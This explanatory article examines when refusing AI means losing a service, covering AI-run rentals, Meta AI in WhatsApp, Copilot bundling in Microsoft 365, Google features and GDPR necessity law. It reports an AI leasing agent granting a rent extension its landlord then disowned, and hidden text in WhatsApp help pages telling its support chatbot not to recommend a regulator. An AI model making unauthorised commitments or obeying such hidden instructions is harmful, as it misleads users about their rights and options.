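# When refusing an AI system means refusing the service itself

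## What does it mean to be unable to refuse an AI system?

Many laws now let people refuse to have a machine process their data or make a decision about them. Many of these laws also contain a necessity exception, which removes the right to refuse where the provider (the company or public body that offers the service and decides to use AI in it) needs the AI to deliver the service. Providers often achieve the same result more directly through contracts that offer the service only with the AI in it. In both cases, a person can refuse the AI only by going without the service.

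Renting a home is one example. Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments* quotes an SFGate reporter who visited apartment buildings around Jack London Square in Oakland, California. One complex of 280 units had no leasing office, and AI handled the tour, the lease signing and management after the tenant moved in. A renter who did not want to deal with AI could only rent somewhere else. Another building did have a woman at the front desk, and when the reporter asked for "Grace P", who had been sending the emails, she explained that Grace was an AI assistant.

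It is hard to say how many renters are in that position. The 16% in the headline comes from EliseAI, a New York company that sells leasing software. According to Smart Cities Dive, EliseAI claims that its clients oversee one in six American rental units, but this doesn't mean that one in six tenants has nobody to talk to. A small test reported in Lee's trade magazine article, *The Bot Is Answering*, gives a better idea of the experience. The magazine sent 195 trial enquiries to leasing teams across the United States in April and May 2026. Every property replied, but nearly half of the supposed renters never heard from a human. The figure is rough because it comes from one magazine's own test.

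### Four things a person may want to refuse

"I don't want the AI" can mean at least four things, and a provider can often grant one while denying the rest.

A person may object to the use of their data to train or improve AI. This is a secondary use, meaning a use for something other than the task the person asked for. Advertising is the other familiar example. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) built small prototypes to find out what happens when users turn such uses off. In one, a patient asks an assistant about a blood pressure reading, and the conversation also feeds an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform. The patient can switch off all three and still get the same answer. The researchers designed the prototype, so this doesn't prove that secondary uses can be separated from the service as cleanly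 in every commercial product. Another prototype suggests that in some products they can't be. A user mentions being vegetarian and short of money, then asks about restaurants in a later session. If the user has told the assistant not to keep the first conversation, it can't recall those details in the second. The user loses part of the service, but much less than all of it.

Other people object to the presence of an AI feature, whatever happens to the data. Futurism described the apartment hunt of Ray Weng, a programmer who often had to talk to an AI that gave vague or repeated answers. Weng said, "I'd rather deal with a person". Kochar and colleagues distinguish consent to adding an AI feature from consent to having it active. For example, someone might be happy to have an assistant in their email program as long as it does nothing until they call on it.

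An automated decision is one that a machine makes about a person with no real human involvement. California's privacy regulations call the tools used for this automated decisionmaking technology, or ADMT. CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that automated systems often sway rental companies' decisions and leave rejected families with little recourse. But a landlord whose employee looks properly at each score before rejecting anyone may fall outside the definition, because the system then influences the decision without making it.

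According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), the medical ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm distinguish a weak right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning done entirely by AI from a strong right to refuse any AI involvement. They think that arguments from autonomy and discrimination support only the weak right. They base the strong right on what they call rational concern, a reasonable worry about what AI will do to the health system as a whole. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) objects that patients can have rational concerns about all sorts of medical practices, so the argument would let them refuse all of those too. This seems a fair objection to a right based on worries about society, but it is much weaker against a patient who simply wants a person to look at their own case.

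Finally, a person may want to refuse a single action by an AI agent, a system that can send, buy, book and decide things as well as answer questions. Suppose an agent is booking a weekend away, as in another of the prototypes by Kochar and colleagues. It has to look up flights, reserve a room, buy a non-refundable ticket and give the airline the traveller's passport details. A traveller could reasonably let the agent search and reserve the room but insist on approving the purchase. None of the broader refusals allows this, because turning the agent off would also stop the search, and opting out of training would not stop the agent from buying the ticket.

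### Refusing, appealing and leaving

A user has a veto when their refusal takes effect and they keep the service. This usually depends on having an equivalent version of the service without the processing they refused. A setting may be enough to keep a user's data out of training, but replacing an automated decision generally requires a member of staff, which is why providers resist it more.

Human appeal, unlike refusal, means that a person with the power to change an automated decision reviews it after it is made. Legislators sometimes treat appeal as a substitute for refusal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) interprets European law as offering people either an opt-out or strong safeguards, and human review is the obvious safeguard. But an appeal requires a decision to contest, so it can help a rejected applicant but not a tenant whose messages have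 gone into a training set or someone who just finds the chatbot useless.

People also cannot refuse an AI system if they learn about it too late. Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed her landlord nearly $4,000 in November 2026. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she received an email agreeing that she could pay on November 30, and then an eviction notice days later. By her account, the leasing agent told her that the complex's AI agent, Olivia, had granted the extension by mistake. The complex had told residents the previous December that the AI could handle rent questions, but the emails to Mack carried no AI label and she thought they came from the office, so she did not know there was an AI to refuse. She has gone to court to reverse the eviction and is living in a hotel while she waits.

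It isn't clear that Mack lost her home because of the AI. *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (Miraflor, 2026) quotes the landlord's spokesman as saying that Mack already knew of the pending eviction and that a payment arrangement would not have changed a lockout the court had ordered. Even by his account, though, the landlord had chosen an agent to speak for it and did not feel bound by what the agent wrote.

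The remaining option is to leave the service. Providers can cite this option as proof that nobody has to accept anything, which is a reasonable argument when the product is cheap and has many competitors. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, includes one from a user who was horrified by an AI company's deal with an online platform and planned to change email provider "even after 20 years". Another user, who was trying to opt out of AI training, said the platform had asked for screenshots showing that its models held their personal information. These individual posts don't show how common the problem is, but they do show how a bad enough refusal procedure can push people towards leaving.

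Leaving a home is much harder than leaving an email provider, and a tenant who moves may face the same AI if the next landlord uses the same software. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) is about choices this serious, which change a life, cannot be undone and close off alternatives. It warns that AI systems can give people the appearance of making such a choice while weakening their ability to make it. The argument is philosophical, not based on measurements, but it fits a renter who "chooses" an AI-run building from a list of only AI-run buildings.

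### How a provider can use AI without asking

Providers have broadly three ways to justify adding AI to a service without asking users separately, though the legal labels vary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, forbids processing personal data unless the provider has one of six lawful grounds, and these three are among the grounds companies use most.

A provider can argue that the AI is necessary because the user asked for a service that cannot run without it, so asking permission again would be pointless. A map application that needs its user's location has a strong claim of this kind. If a regulator or court accepts the claim, the user can refuse the AI only by refusing the service. European and Californian law test such claims differently, but under both the result depends on what counts as "the service".

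A provider can also say that the user agreed to the AI because it was in the terms. Most consumer terms are adhesion contracts, which one side writes and the other must accept or reject whole. They usually rely on bundled consent, in which one agreement covers several uses or is a condition of access to the service. Kochar and colleagues note that in the United States, simply continuing to use a service can count as the user's choice. A user who objects to one clause has to reject the entire contract and so loses the service, as they would if the AI were found necessary to it. A court may refuse to enforce a term under the doctrine of unconscionability if the bargaining was unfair (the procedural part) and the term is too harsh (the substantive part), but this requires a lawsuit, which most people will not bring over a chatbot.

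The provider can also rely on its own interests, such as cutting costs, catching fraud or improving the product. This is a weaker justification, because the provider partly admits that the service could run without the AI. The GDPR therefore lets people object to processing on this ground, and the provider must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. An objection may fail, but people can make one without giving up the service. So whether refusing the AI means losing the service depends mainly on the other two justifications, necessity and consent in the terms, which gives a provider that wants few refusals a strong reason to prefer them.

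### A letting company with one channel

Take an invented letting company that manages several thousand flats. It used to have an office with staff, and it closed the office. The only way to reach the company now is through an AI agent, and no phone number or counter leads to a person. Every applicant accepts the same standard terms, which describe the service as "AI-managed letting". The agent does five things:

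- (a) It accepts or rejects applicants.
- (b) It handles repair requests, deciding how urgent each one is and sending out a contractor.
- (c) It reads the tenant's mailbox, which applicants must link when they apply, to collect payslips, references and messages about the tenancy.
- (d) It trains on its conversations with applicants and tenants.
- (e) It sells add-on services such as insurance, broadband and cleaning, and puts them on the monthly bill.

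Little of this is far-fetched. EliseAI advertises software that answers enquiries, books tours, screens prospects and automates maintenance operations. The mailbox detail comes from personal AI agents that can, for example, book a flight unsupervised. Kochar and colleagues say such agents need privileged access to sensitive data.

It is not obvious which of the five are necessary. Applicants need an answer, but it may not have to come from a machine. Tenants must be able to report a broken boiler, and the AI agent is the only way to do so. Applicants could upload their payslips by hand, though the company may reply that documents are harder to forge when they come straight from the employer's email. It may also say that the agent will get worse at handling repairs for everybody if it stops learning from conversations. The company could defend even the add-ons if the income from them keeps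 the rent down.

Whether the AI is necessary depends on how the service is defined. If the service is a home to rent, landlords provided that for a very long time without any of the five. If it is a home at this rent, some of them may be hard to remove. EliseAI claims that its automation cuts about 52% of the hours that landlords' staff spend on leasing and resident administration, and someone would have to pay for those hours if staff had to work them again. If the service is "AI-managed letting", the phrase used in the terms, the AI is necessary by definition.

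The difficulty is that the company wrote that description, so it can define the service in a way that makes its claim of necessity true. Kochar and colleagues observe something similar with rules that limit companies to the data they need for a purpose, because companies tend to pick broad purposes such as "improving services". Their audit of 30 AI products shows how natural it can look to define a service by its AI. When they counted which products let users turn an AI feature off, they left out standalone chatbots because the AI is the product. That is right for a chatbot, but a letting company could seek the same treatment by calling its product an AI letting agent.

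Kochar and colleagues would measure necessity against the task the user authorised, not the company's purposes. This is an improvement because the company would no longer set the standard. But as the researchers acknowledge, it is hard to determine what data a task needs when someone has described it in ordinary language. A user who asks "Find me a flat", for example, has not said who should read the application.

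The company doesn't have to be acting in bad faith, either. EliseAI's *Built to Automate & Scale Your Operations* reports that landlords who use the vendor's AI across the whole tenancy have occupancy rates 2.5 percentage points higher, on average, than its baseline. The vendor is comparing its own customers, and the landlords who buy everything may be better run to begin with. Still, a manager who believed the number would bundle all five functions without considering anyone's right to refuse. After closing its office, the company can truthfully tell a regulator that it has nobody but the agent to take a repair request, even though its own decision caused this.

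## Where do people now meet AI that they cannot turn off?

Companies have added AI to products that people already relied on. The two best documented cases are Meta AI in WhatsApp and Copilot in Microsoft 365, because regulators have pursued both. WhatsApp users can't remove the assistant, but they can ignore it without losing anything. Microsoft 365 subscribers can switch Copilot off, but many still pay for it. The audit by Kochar and colleagues counted the AI products that have an off switch, but that count doesn't show what people lose or keep paying for when they use one.

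### Meta AI in WhatsApp

AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Meta built its general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, placing it prominently on the screen and in the search bar although users had not asked for it. In this July 2025 announcement, Italy's competition regulator said Meta may be "imposing" the assistant on its users.

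Users still can't remove Meta AI from WhatsApp, as Medina's Spanish-language guide *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* (26 November 2026) confirms. They can delete their chats with the assistant and what they told it. The assistant is also taking up more of the app. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026), a test version from early November puts conversations with Meta AI in the main chat list, where users can give each one a name and a photo. People who use the assistant will probably find that convenient.

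WhatsApp users can't refuse the presence of the assistant, though they don't have to type anything to it. The AGCM had a more serious worry that the assistant's answers become more useful as it collects information about a person, so users may come to depend on it without ever comparing it with anything else. Nobody has tested that prediction, and the AGCM made it when it opened the case, before gathering most of its evidence.

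WhatsApp and its competitors are free, but leaving WhatsApp is hard because a messaging app is only useful if the people you want to reach are on it. Someone who leaves over Meta AI has to persuade their family, their child's school and their plumber to move too.

Regulators then turned to Meta's treatment of rival assistants. In October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only one there. The AGCM widened its case in November to cover the new terms and ordered Meta in December to suspend them (AGCM, *Meta AI*, 2025). The European Commission opened an investigation into the ban the same month and extended it to Italy in April 2026. The AGCM then closed its case on 8 June (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, Reuters, 2026). Radiocor's Italian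 newswire report *Meta* explains that the AGCM no longer had the power to apply the EU rule on abuse of dominance to Meta's conduct.

The next day, the Commission gave Meta five working days to let rival assistants back in on the old terms, free of charge (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had tried to settle the matter by offering paid access in March and a free month in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban. It had imposed interim measures only once before under its current competition rules. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the order can last up to three years while the investigation continues.

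The Commission's order helps people who want a different assistant in WhatsApp, but it does nothing for people who want none. The Italian case began over whether Meta could put an assistant in front of people who hadn't requested one, while the order is about whether other companies can offer theirs too. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the decision preserved people's choice of "the AI assistants they want to use with WhatsApp". The Commission hasn't finished its investigation, but because the case it describes is about rivals' access, it may never rule on whether Meta could install the assistant unasked.

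Mendes (2026), in *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts*, reported that WhatsApp had extended its parental controls to teenagers' accounts and added restrictions on Meta AI. These restrictions are weaker than an off switch, and parents control them. But they suggest that WhatsApp can limit the assistant on one account without breaking messaging, so it would be hard for Meta to argue that the app can't work without the assistant.

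WhatsApp has also put AI into its customer support, including the support for people who are trying to leave. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes hidden text in WhatsApp's help pages that only an AI would pick up. The notes were instructions not to recommend a data protection regulator to people who couldn't delete their accounts, and not to cite the relevant law once a person had mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp tells users in its European privacy policy that they can complain to a regulator. Saltman writes for Redact, which sells privacy software and so benefits from stories like this one, but WhatsApp confirmed to WIRED that the notes were meant for its support chatbot. It said they had shown up in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed, but that doesn't explain why it wrote them.

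### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025. It also raised prices. In Australia, the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. According to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*, Microsoft had 84 million consumer subscribers when it announced the change worldwide, and most of them were to get Copilot.

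Existing subscribers could avoid both the AI and the price rise by moving to a "Classic" plan, which had the old features at the old price. ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the announcement of a lawsuit by Australia's consumer regulator, alleges that Microsoft hid this plan from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft told them about Copilot and the higher price in two emails and a blog post, which mentioned no alternative except cancelling. To find Classic, a subscriber had to go to their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. If all 2.7 million had renewed at the new price, they would have paid roughly A$108–135 million more a year in total. Many presumably wanted Copilot or would have ignored the cheaper plan, so the loss from the alleged concealment must be smaller.

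Subscribers could not easily threaten to cancel. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, called the Office apps essential in many people's lives and said they had "limited substitutes". Subscribers who wanted to refuse Copilot had to start cancelling the whole package before they learned that they could keep it without Copilot.

In its defence, Microsoft defines the service so that the AI is part of it, as the invented letting company does. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out the argument. Microsoft argues that delivering the latest innovations is "the essence of a subscription software model", so adding Copilot continued the product that people had already bought. It also denies that Copilot is a separate AI product, calling it an umbrella brand for features that keep evolving.

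Maddocks doubts that this will work in court. The argument is a reason for adding Copilot, but the ACCC's complaint is that the renewal emails left out Classic, which Microsoft admits. Microsoft also says that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary deal for people who were already cancelling, so it belonged on the cancellation page. It points out that a support article and a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic, but Maddocks thinks that a court will give more weight to the main message of the emails. The defence also says that Classic was a downgrade because it would receive no further AI-related updates. That is an odd objection to a plan for people who don't want AI. Microsoft's intention to discontinue Classic matters more.

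Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion* that Microsoft apologised to its Australian subscribers and offered refunds ten days after the ACCC sued. Customers could keep Copilot by doing nothing, or switch to Classic and get money back, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. But Bishop (2025), in *Can’t use ‘Correction*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, describes clicking the link in the email and getting a message that she was "not eligible for this offer". Support staff suggested trying again in 24 hours, or cancelling and resubscribing. This is one customer's account, and there's no way to know how many others had the same problem.

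In July 2025, Turner warned in *Microsoft 365 prices have risen by up to £30 a year*, a guide for the British consumer organisation Which?, that people who cancelled a Microsoft 365 Classic subscription couldn't get it back. Turner added that Classic required an annual subscription and that Microsoft might phase it out in mid-2026. By April 2026, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic Explained*, Microsoft was describing Classic as a limited downgrade option for some existing Family subscribers and didn't list it publicly or sell it directly.

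Microsoft stopped offering the plans without AI to new subscribers. In Britain, a Personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, the version without it, according to *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026). New customers can buy Office 2024 outright instead, but Microsoft states that the purchase covers one computer and doesn't include an upgrade or the subscription's cloud storage and advanced security. Turner mentions the free online version of Office and a Basic plan at £19.99 a year, which has a tenth of the Personal plan's storage.

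Anyone with a Copilot plan can turn Copilot off in Word and other main apps. Microsoft said it added the settings because people sometimes don't want AI help or aren't allowed to use it, for example in academic work. Turner points out that turning it off doesn't reduce the price, so subscribers still pay for AI they don't use. The extra £25 may not all be for AI, because Microsoft says that in Australia, apart from currency adjustments, these were the first price rises since it launched the plans in about 2013 and 2014. But Microsoft also sold the old features without AI at the old price, so £25 is a fair measure of what a British customer without access to Classic pays extra for the bundle.

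Other regulators have followed Australia. Italy's AGCM opened a case in June 2026. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into the "Microsoft 365" subscription price* (2026) goes a little further than the Australian complaint by suggesting that Microsoft may have used an aggressive commercial practice that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on 27 July. CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) schedules evidence gathering until December 2026 and states that the regulator has made no finding. In Australia, Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, and the court had yet to decide the case.

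### Why companies offer a way out

Microsoft created Classic before any regulator sued, and says the plan was meant to keep people who were about to leave. Competition should work this way, but only subscribers willing to start cancelling benefited. The ACCC's case depended on such people. The regulator credits consumers who found Classic on the cancellation page and reported it, as well as discussions on Reddit. Microsoft offered refunds after the lawsuit, and Meta made its offers to rival assistants while the Commission was pursuing it.

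None of these proceedings has established a right to refuse the AI. The Australian and British cases are about whether Microsoft told customers the truth about their options, and a win for the ACCC would mean penalties, refunds and clearer emails. The ACCC argues that the emails were misleading because Classic, a plan without AI, existed. If Microsoft had never created Classic, "accept Copilot or cancel" would have described the choice accurately. A cynical company might conclude that the safest course is to offer no alternative at all. The AGCM's theory of an aggressive practice might apply to such a company, but the AGCM has only just begun to investigate.

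### Google's inbox and search page

Google bundled its AI in much the same way in January 2025, when it added its Gemini assistant, previously a paid extra, to the business plans of Workspace, its email and office software, and raised the prices. At the end of 2025, people could remove Gemini from their Gmail inbox by turning off a group of "smart features", but this also turned off spellchecking and the sorting of mail into categories. Unlike Microsoft's users, they paid no more money but lost older features that they may have used for years.

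Google Search users could not permanently turn off AI Overviews, the generated answers above the links, at that time. They could choose a "Web" filter that showed only links, but had to choose it again for each search. A short post from Fordham University lists Google's answers, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot button and Apple Intelligence as features that many users feel they never requested. According to the post, the available opt-outs depend on the company and the region, so two people with the same app can have different ways to refuse.

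Publishers had worse options than searchers. A news site could keep its articles out of Google's AI answers by blocking Google's search crawler, but that also removed the site from the search results. It could instead tell Google not to show previews of its pages, but then its ordinary links lost their previews too. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for these answers, including whether publishers could refuse without losing access to Google Search. A publisher that depends on Google for readers is in a similar position to a tenant choosing among AI-run buildings, because refusing the AI means giving up a service it needs.

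### When somebody else chooses the AI

WhatsApp users and Microsoft subscribers are customers who can threaten to leave, but people often meet AI because someone else has decided to use it on them. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Raconteur, a business magazine, that people can choose not to buy a handgun but "you can't choose not to get shot by one". He also cites fundraising email, since nobody can tell their email program to delete every message that an AI wrote. In the same article, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that opting out of generative AI is impossible because companies don't know whose data went into their models and would have to retrain them to remove it. Her argument is strong for data that companies have already used but less convincing for future training, since a company can leave a person's new conversations out.

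Job applicants have very little power to refuse AI screening. The employer chooses the software, and the applicant may not know that it exists. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its tools. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue age discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the claims. An applicant who objected to the software could only have withdrawn, and the next employer might have used the same vendor.

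AI note-taking in clinics is probably easier to refuse. The software records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. If a patient refuses it, the doctor can write the notes by hand, which takes a few more minutes, and the patient keeps the same doctor and the same treatment. But this only works if the doctor asks before recording. Refusing also gets harder if a clinic shortens its appointments because the software saves time, since the doctor would then have no time left to write notes.

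Customer service falls somewhere between the two. Some of the supposed renters in Lee's leasing test who never heard from a human might have reached one by insisting. Unlike a shop or a landlord, a public office usually has no competitor. If a benefits office answered only through a chatbot, a claimant who refused to use it would lose the benefit.

### The cases compared

| Case | What people can refuse | How | What it costs them |
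|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI in WhatsApp (November 2026) | Using it, but not having it in the app | Ignore it and delete any chats with it | Nothing to ignore it; to be rid of it, their contacts on WhatsApp |
| Microsoft 365, existing subscribers (April 2026) | Copilot and the higher price, if Microsoft still offers them Classic | Start cancelling and look for the Classic plan | Future AI updates, and possibly the plan itself if Microsoft ends it |
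| Microsoft 365, new subscribers | Using Copilot, but not paying for it | Change a setting in the main apps | £25 a year more than Classic in Britain |
| Gemini in Gmail (end of 2025) | Gemini, together with older features | Turn off "smart features" | Spellchecking and sorted mail |
| AI answers in Google Search, for searchers (end of 2025) | The answers, one search at a time | Choose the "Web" filter | Extra effort on every search |
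| AI answers in Google Search, for publishers (end of 2025) | Use of their articles in the answers | Block the search crawler or all previews | Their place in search results, or the previews that attract readers |
| AI screening of job applications | Usually nothing | Withdraw the application | The chance of the job |
| AI note-taking in clinics | The recording, if the doctor asks first | Say no | Little, as long as the doctor has time to write notes |
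| AI-run apartment building in Oakland | Nothing, short of renting elsewhere | Find another building | The home |

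## When is AI "necessary" for a contract under European law?

In Australia, Microsoft is defending Copilot as part of the product its subscribers had already bought. In the EU, a company that makes a similar argument about personal data has to prove it. Two provisions of the GDPR let a company rely on its contract with a customer, but only where the processing is "necessary" for that contract. If the company proves necessity under either provision, the customer cannot refuse the processing.

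### The two exceptions

Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data, covers processing that a company needs to perform a contract with someone, or to take steps the person asked for before signing one. An online shop, for instance, needs an address to deliver a parcel. People can withdraw their consent, and they can object to processing based on the company's own interests, but neither right applies to processing based on a contract. A customer who wants that processing to stop has to end the contract.

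Article 22 restricts automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. Typical examples are a loan refused by a scoring model and a driver deactivated by fraud software (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A company may take such a decision only if a law authorises it, the person explicitly consents, or the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person (Article 22(2)(a)). Under the contract exception, the person can't insist that a human decide, but can ask a human to review the decision afterwards.

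A company that relies on a contract to justify automating an important decision must show under Article 6 of the GDPR that it needs the personal data, and under Article 22 that it needs to make the decision without human involvement. A landlord, for example, could easily show that it needs to know an applicant's income but fail to show that no employee could read the payslip.

### Facebook's advertising

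The test for Article 6(1)(b) comes mostly from a long dispute over advertising. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Facebook stopped relying on consent for personalised advertising and used its terms of service instead. Users had to accept the new terms or lose their accounts. Facebook argued that personalised advertisements were part of the personalised service it offered, so it could not perform the contract without them. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect.

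The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out its general view in Guidelines 2/2019, on online services. A regulator that follows the guidelines first works out what the contract is mainly for, based on the provider's own description, its advertising and what an ordinary user would expect. If the contract bundles several services that the provider could deliver separately, the regulator tests each one by itself. If the provider has a realistic and less intrusive way to deliver the main service without the processing in question, that processing isn't necessary, however useful the provider finds it.

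In one example from the guidelines, a shop needs a customer's home address to deliver a parcel, but not if the customer collects it from a pick-up point. Either way, it doesn't need a profile of the customer's tastes, even if the contract mentions one. The EDPB thought the contract ground would generally not cover improving a service, preventing fraud or targeting advertisements. It was more lenient about personalised content. A news service that promises to select articles for each reader may need to know what the reader likes, but a hotel booking site doesn't need to base suggestions on a customer's past bookings.

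Providers could use the reasoning in the news example to their advantage. How a provider advertises its service is evidence of what the contract is for, so a company that features AI in all its advertising strengthens its claim that customers came for the AI. The EDPB relies on the ordinary user's expectations as a safeguard, but advertising partly shapes those expectations. Common practice can shape them too, since ordinary tenants would expect an AI agent if every landlord in their city used one.

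Ireland's regulator supervises Meta, Facebook's owner, for the whole EU because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin. In a draft decision that became public in October 2021, the regulator accepted the contract argument. Ten other national regulators objected, and in December 2022 the EDPB overruled the Irish regulator, finding that Facebook and Instagram did not need personalised advertising to perform their contracts with users. The Irish regulator then fined Meta €390 million, partly for failing to explain clearly which legal ground it was using. Two weeks later it fined WhatsApp €5.5 million for using the contract ground to justify improving its service. That decision is directly relevant to companies that train AI on their customers' conversations.

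The decisions took four and a half years, and they didn't stop the advertising. In April 2023, Meta moved to a different legal ground, its own legitimate interests. This still helped users, because they could now object and keep their accounts. A company that loses an argument about necessity rarely has to abandon the processing, but it usually has to find another ground that gives people some way to refuse.

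### "Objectively indispensable"

The EU's Court of Justice gave its own answer in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had barred Facebook from combining its users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites without their consent. Meta challenged the ban, and the German court asked the Court of Justice whether Meta could justify the practice by its contract with users.

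The Court held that processing must be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what the company owes the user. The company must show that it could not achieve the main subject matter of the contract without the processing. It is not enough that the contract mentions the processing or that the processing is useful. There must be no "workable, less intrusive alternatives". Like the EDPB, the Court required judges to test separable services one at a time.

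Meta had argued that it needed the data to personalise what users saw and to let them move smoothly between its products. The Court accepted that personalised content is useful to users but doubted that it was necessary, since Meta could offer an equivalent alternative without it. The Court also doubted the second argument, because nobody has to join Instagram to use Facebook, so the link between them can't be indispensable to either. It left the final decision to the German judges but gave them little room to rule for Meta.

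The Court was stricter about personalisation than the EDPB's guidelines. Meta had a better claim than most companies that personalisation was its product, because few people would recognise Facebook without a feed chosen for them, but the Court was not persuaded. Since 2023, a provider that defines its service as including AI therefore has a weaker case than the news example suggests.

The Court applied the test again in *Mousse* in January 2025. The French railway's online ticket seller made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame", and argued that this was necessary to address them in the customary way. The judges answered that the company could use a polite greeting that suits everyone.

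That alternative cost almost nothing, so the case doesn't settle how expensive an alternative can be before it stops being "workable", which is the question that matters most for AI. A bank could hire people to read every loan application. If the extra wages make this unworkable, nearly any AI that replaces staff will become necessary once the staff have gone. If wages don't count at all, a provider could hardly ever call AI necessary for work that people once did. The Court has not chosen between these readings. "Indispensable" points towards the second, while "workable" suggests that the judges would take some account of cost.

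### Ten thousand job applications

The Court of Justice has said much less about necessity under Article 22, so the main authority is the guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under them, a company must also consider less intrusive methods first. The regulators acknowledged that companies automate decisions to be faster, more consistent or better at avoiding bad debts, but thought these reasons would not always be enough.

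The regulators' best-known example is a popular employer that advertises a job and receives tens of thousands of applications. The employer may find it practically impossible to pick out suitable candidates without first using a machine to remove irrelevant applications. The regulators thought an automated decision may then be necessary to draw up a shortlist.

The employer in this example could have hired people to read the applications. The regulators evidently thought that hiring so many readers would be unreasonable, so their test does take cost into account. They also had an exceptional event in mind. But applicants can now have an AI write and send applications for them, so large numbers are becoming ordinary. An employer that receives that many every month can make the same argument every month, so the exception could grow considerably without a change in the law.

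The EDPB may soon have to revisit the example. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement, in which national regulators investigate the same topic together.

### The SCHUFA judgment

After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score.

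In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-634/21, that producing a score can be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because Article 22 would have covered the lender, which doesn't know how the score was calculated, but not the credit bureau, which does. Rijo notes that the ruling covers landlords who rely on scores as well as banks.

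The Court also settled that Article 22 is a ban, not a right that people have to claim. Regulators had read it that way since 2017, although its wording, a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, could mean that a company may go ahead until somebody complains. Under the ban, a company must have one of the three exceptions in place before it automates the decision. This matters for applicants who never learn that a machine rejected them.

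The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by buying the decision from a vendor, or by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. It doesn't narrow the necessity exception. The Court did not have to decide what "necessary" means in Article 22(2)(a). Instead, it asked the German judges to check whether a national law validly authorised the scoring.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle the meaning of "necessary" by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its version of Article 22 kept the three exceptions but added that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, includes the proposed wording, with later edits, in its *Presidency compromise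 text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, a company could automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to choose the least intrusive.

That last sentence would have narrowed the test. Under the existing guidelines, a company compares automation with every other effective method, including having a member of staff do the task. The proposal would have limited the comparison to other automated methods.

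The Commission defended the change as a matter of legal certainty, and industry lobbyists called it a step in the right direction. Their best argument is that a human can make almost any decision, given enough time and money. If "necessary" meant that no human could do the job, the exception would cover almost nothing, and legislators presumably meant it to cover something. But the regulators never read "necessary" that strictly, as their example of the job applications shows. The Commission could have met the concern by writing that example into the law. Instead, it chose wording that would also let an employer with twelve applicants use the exception.

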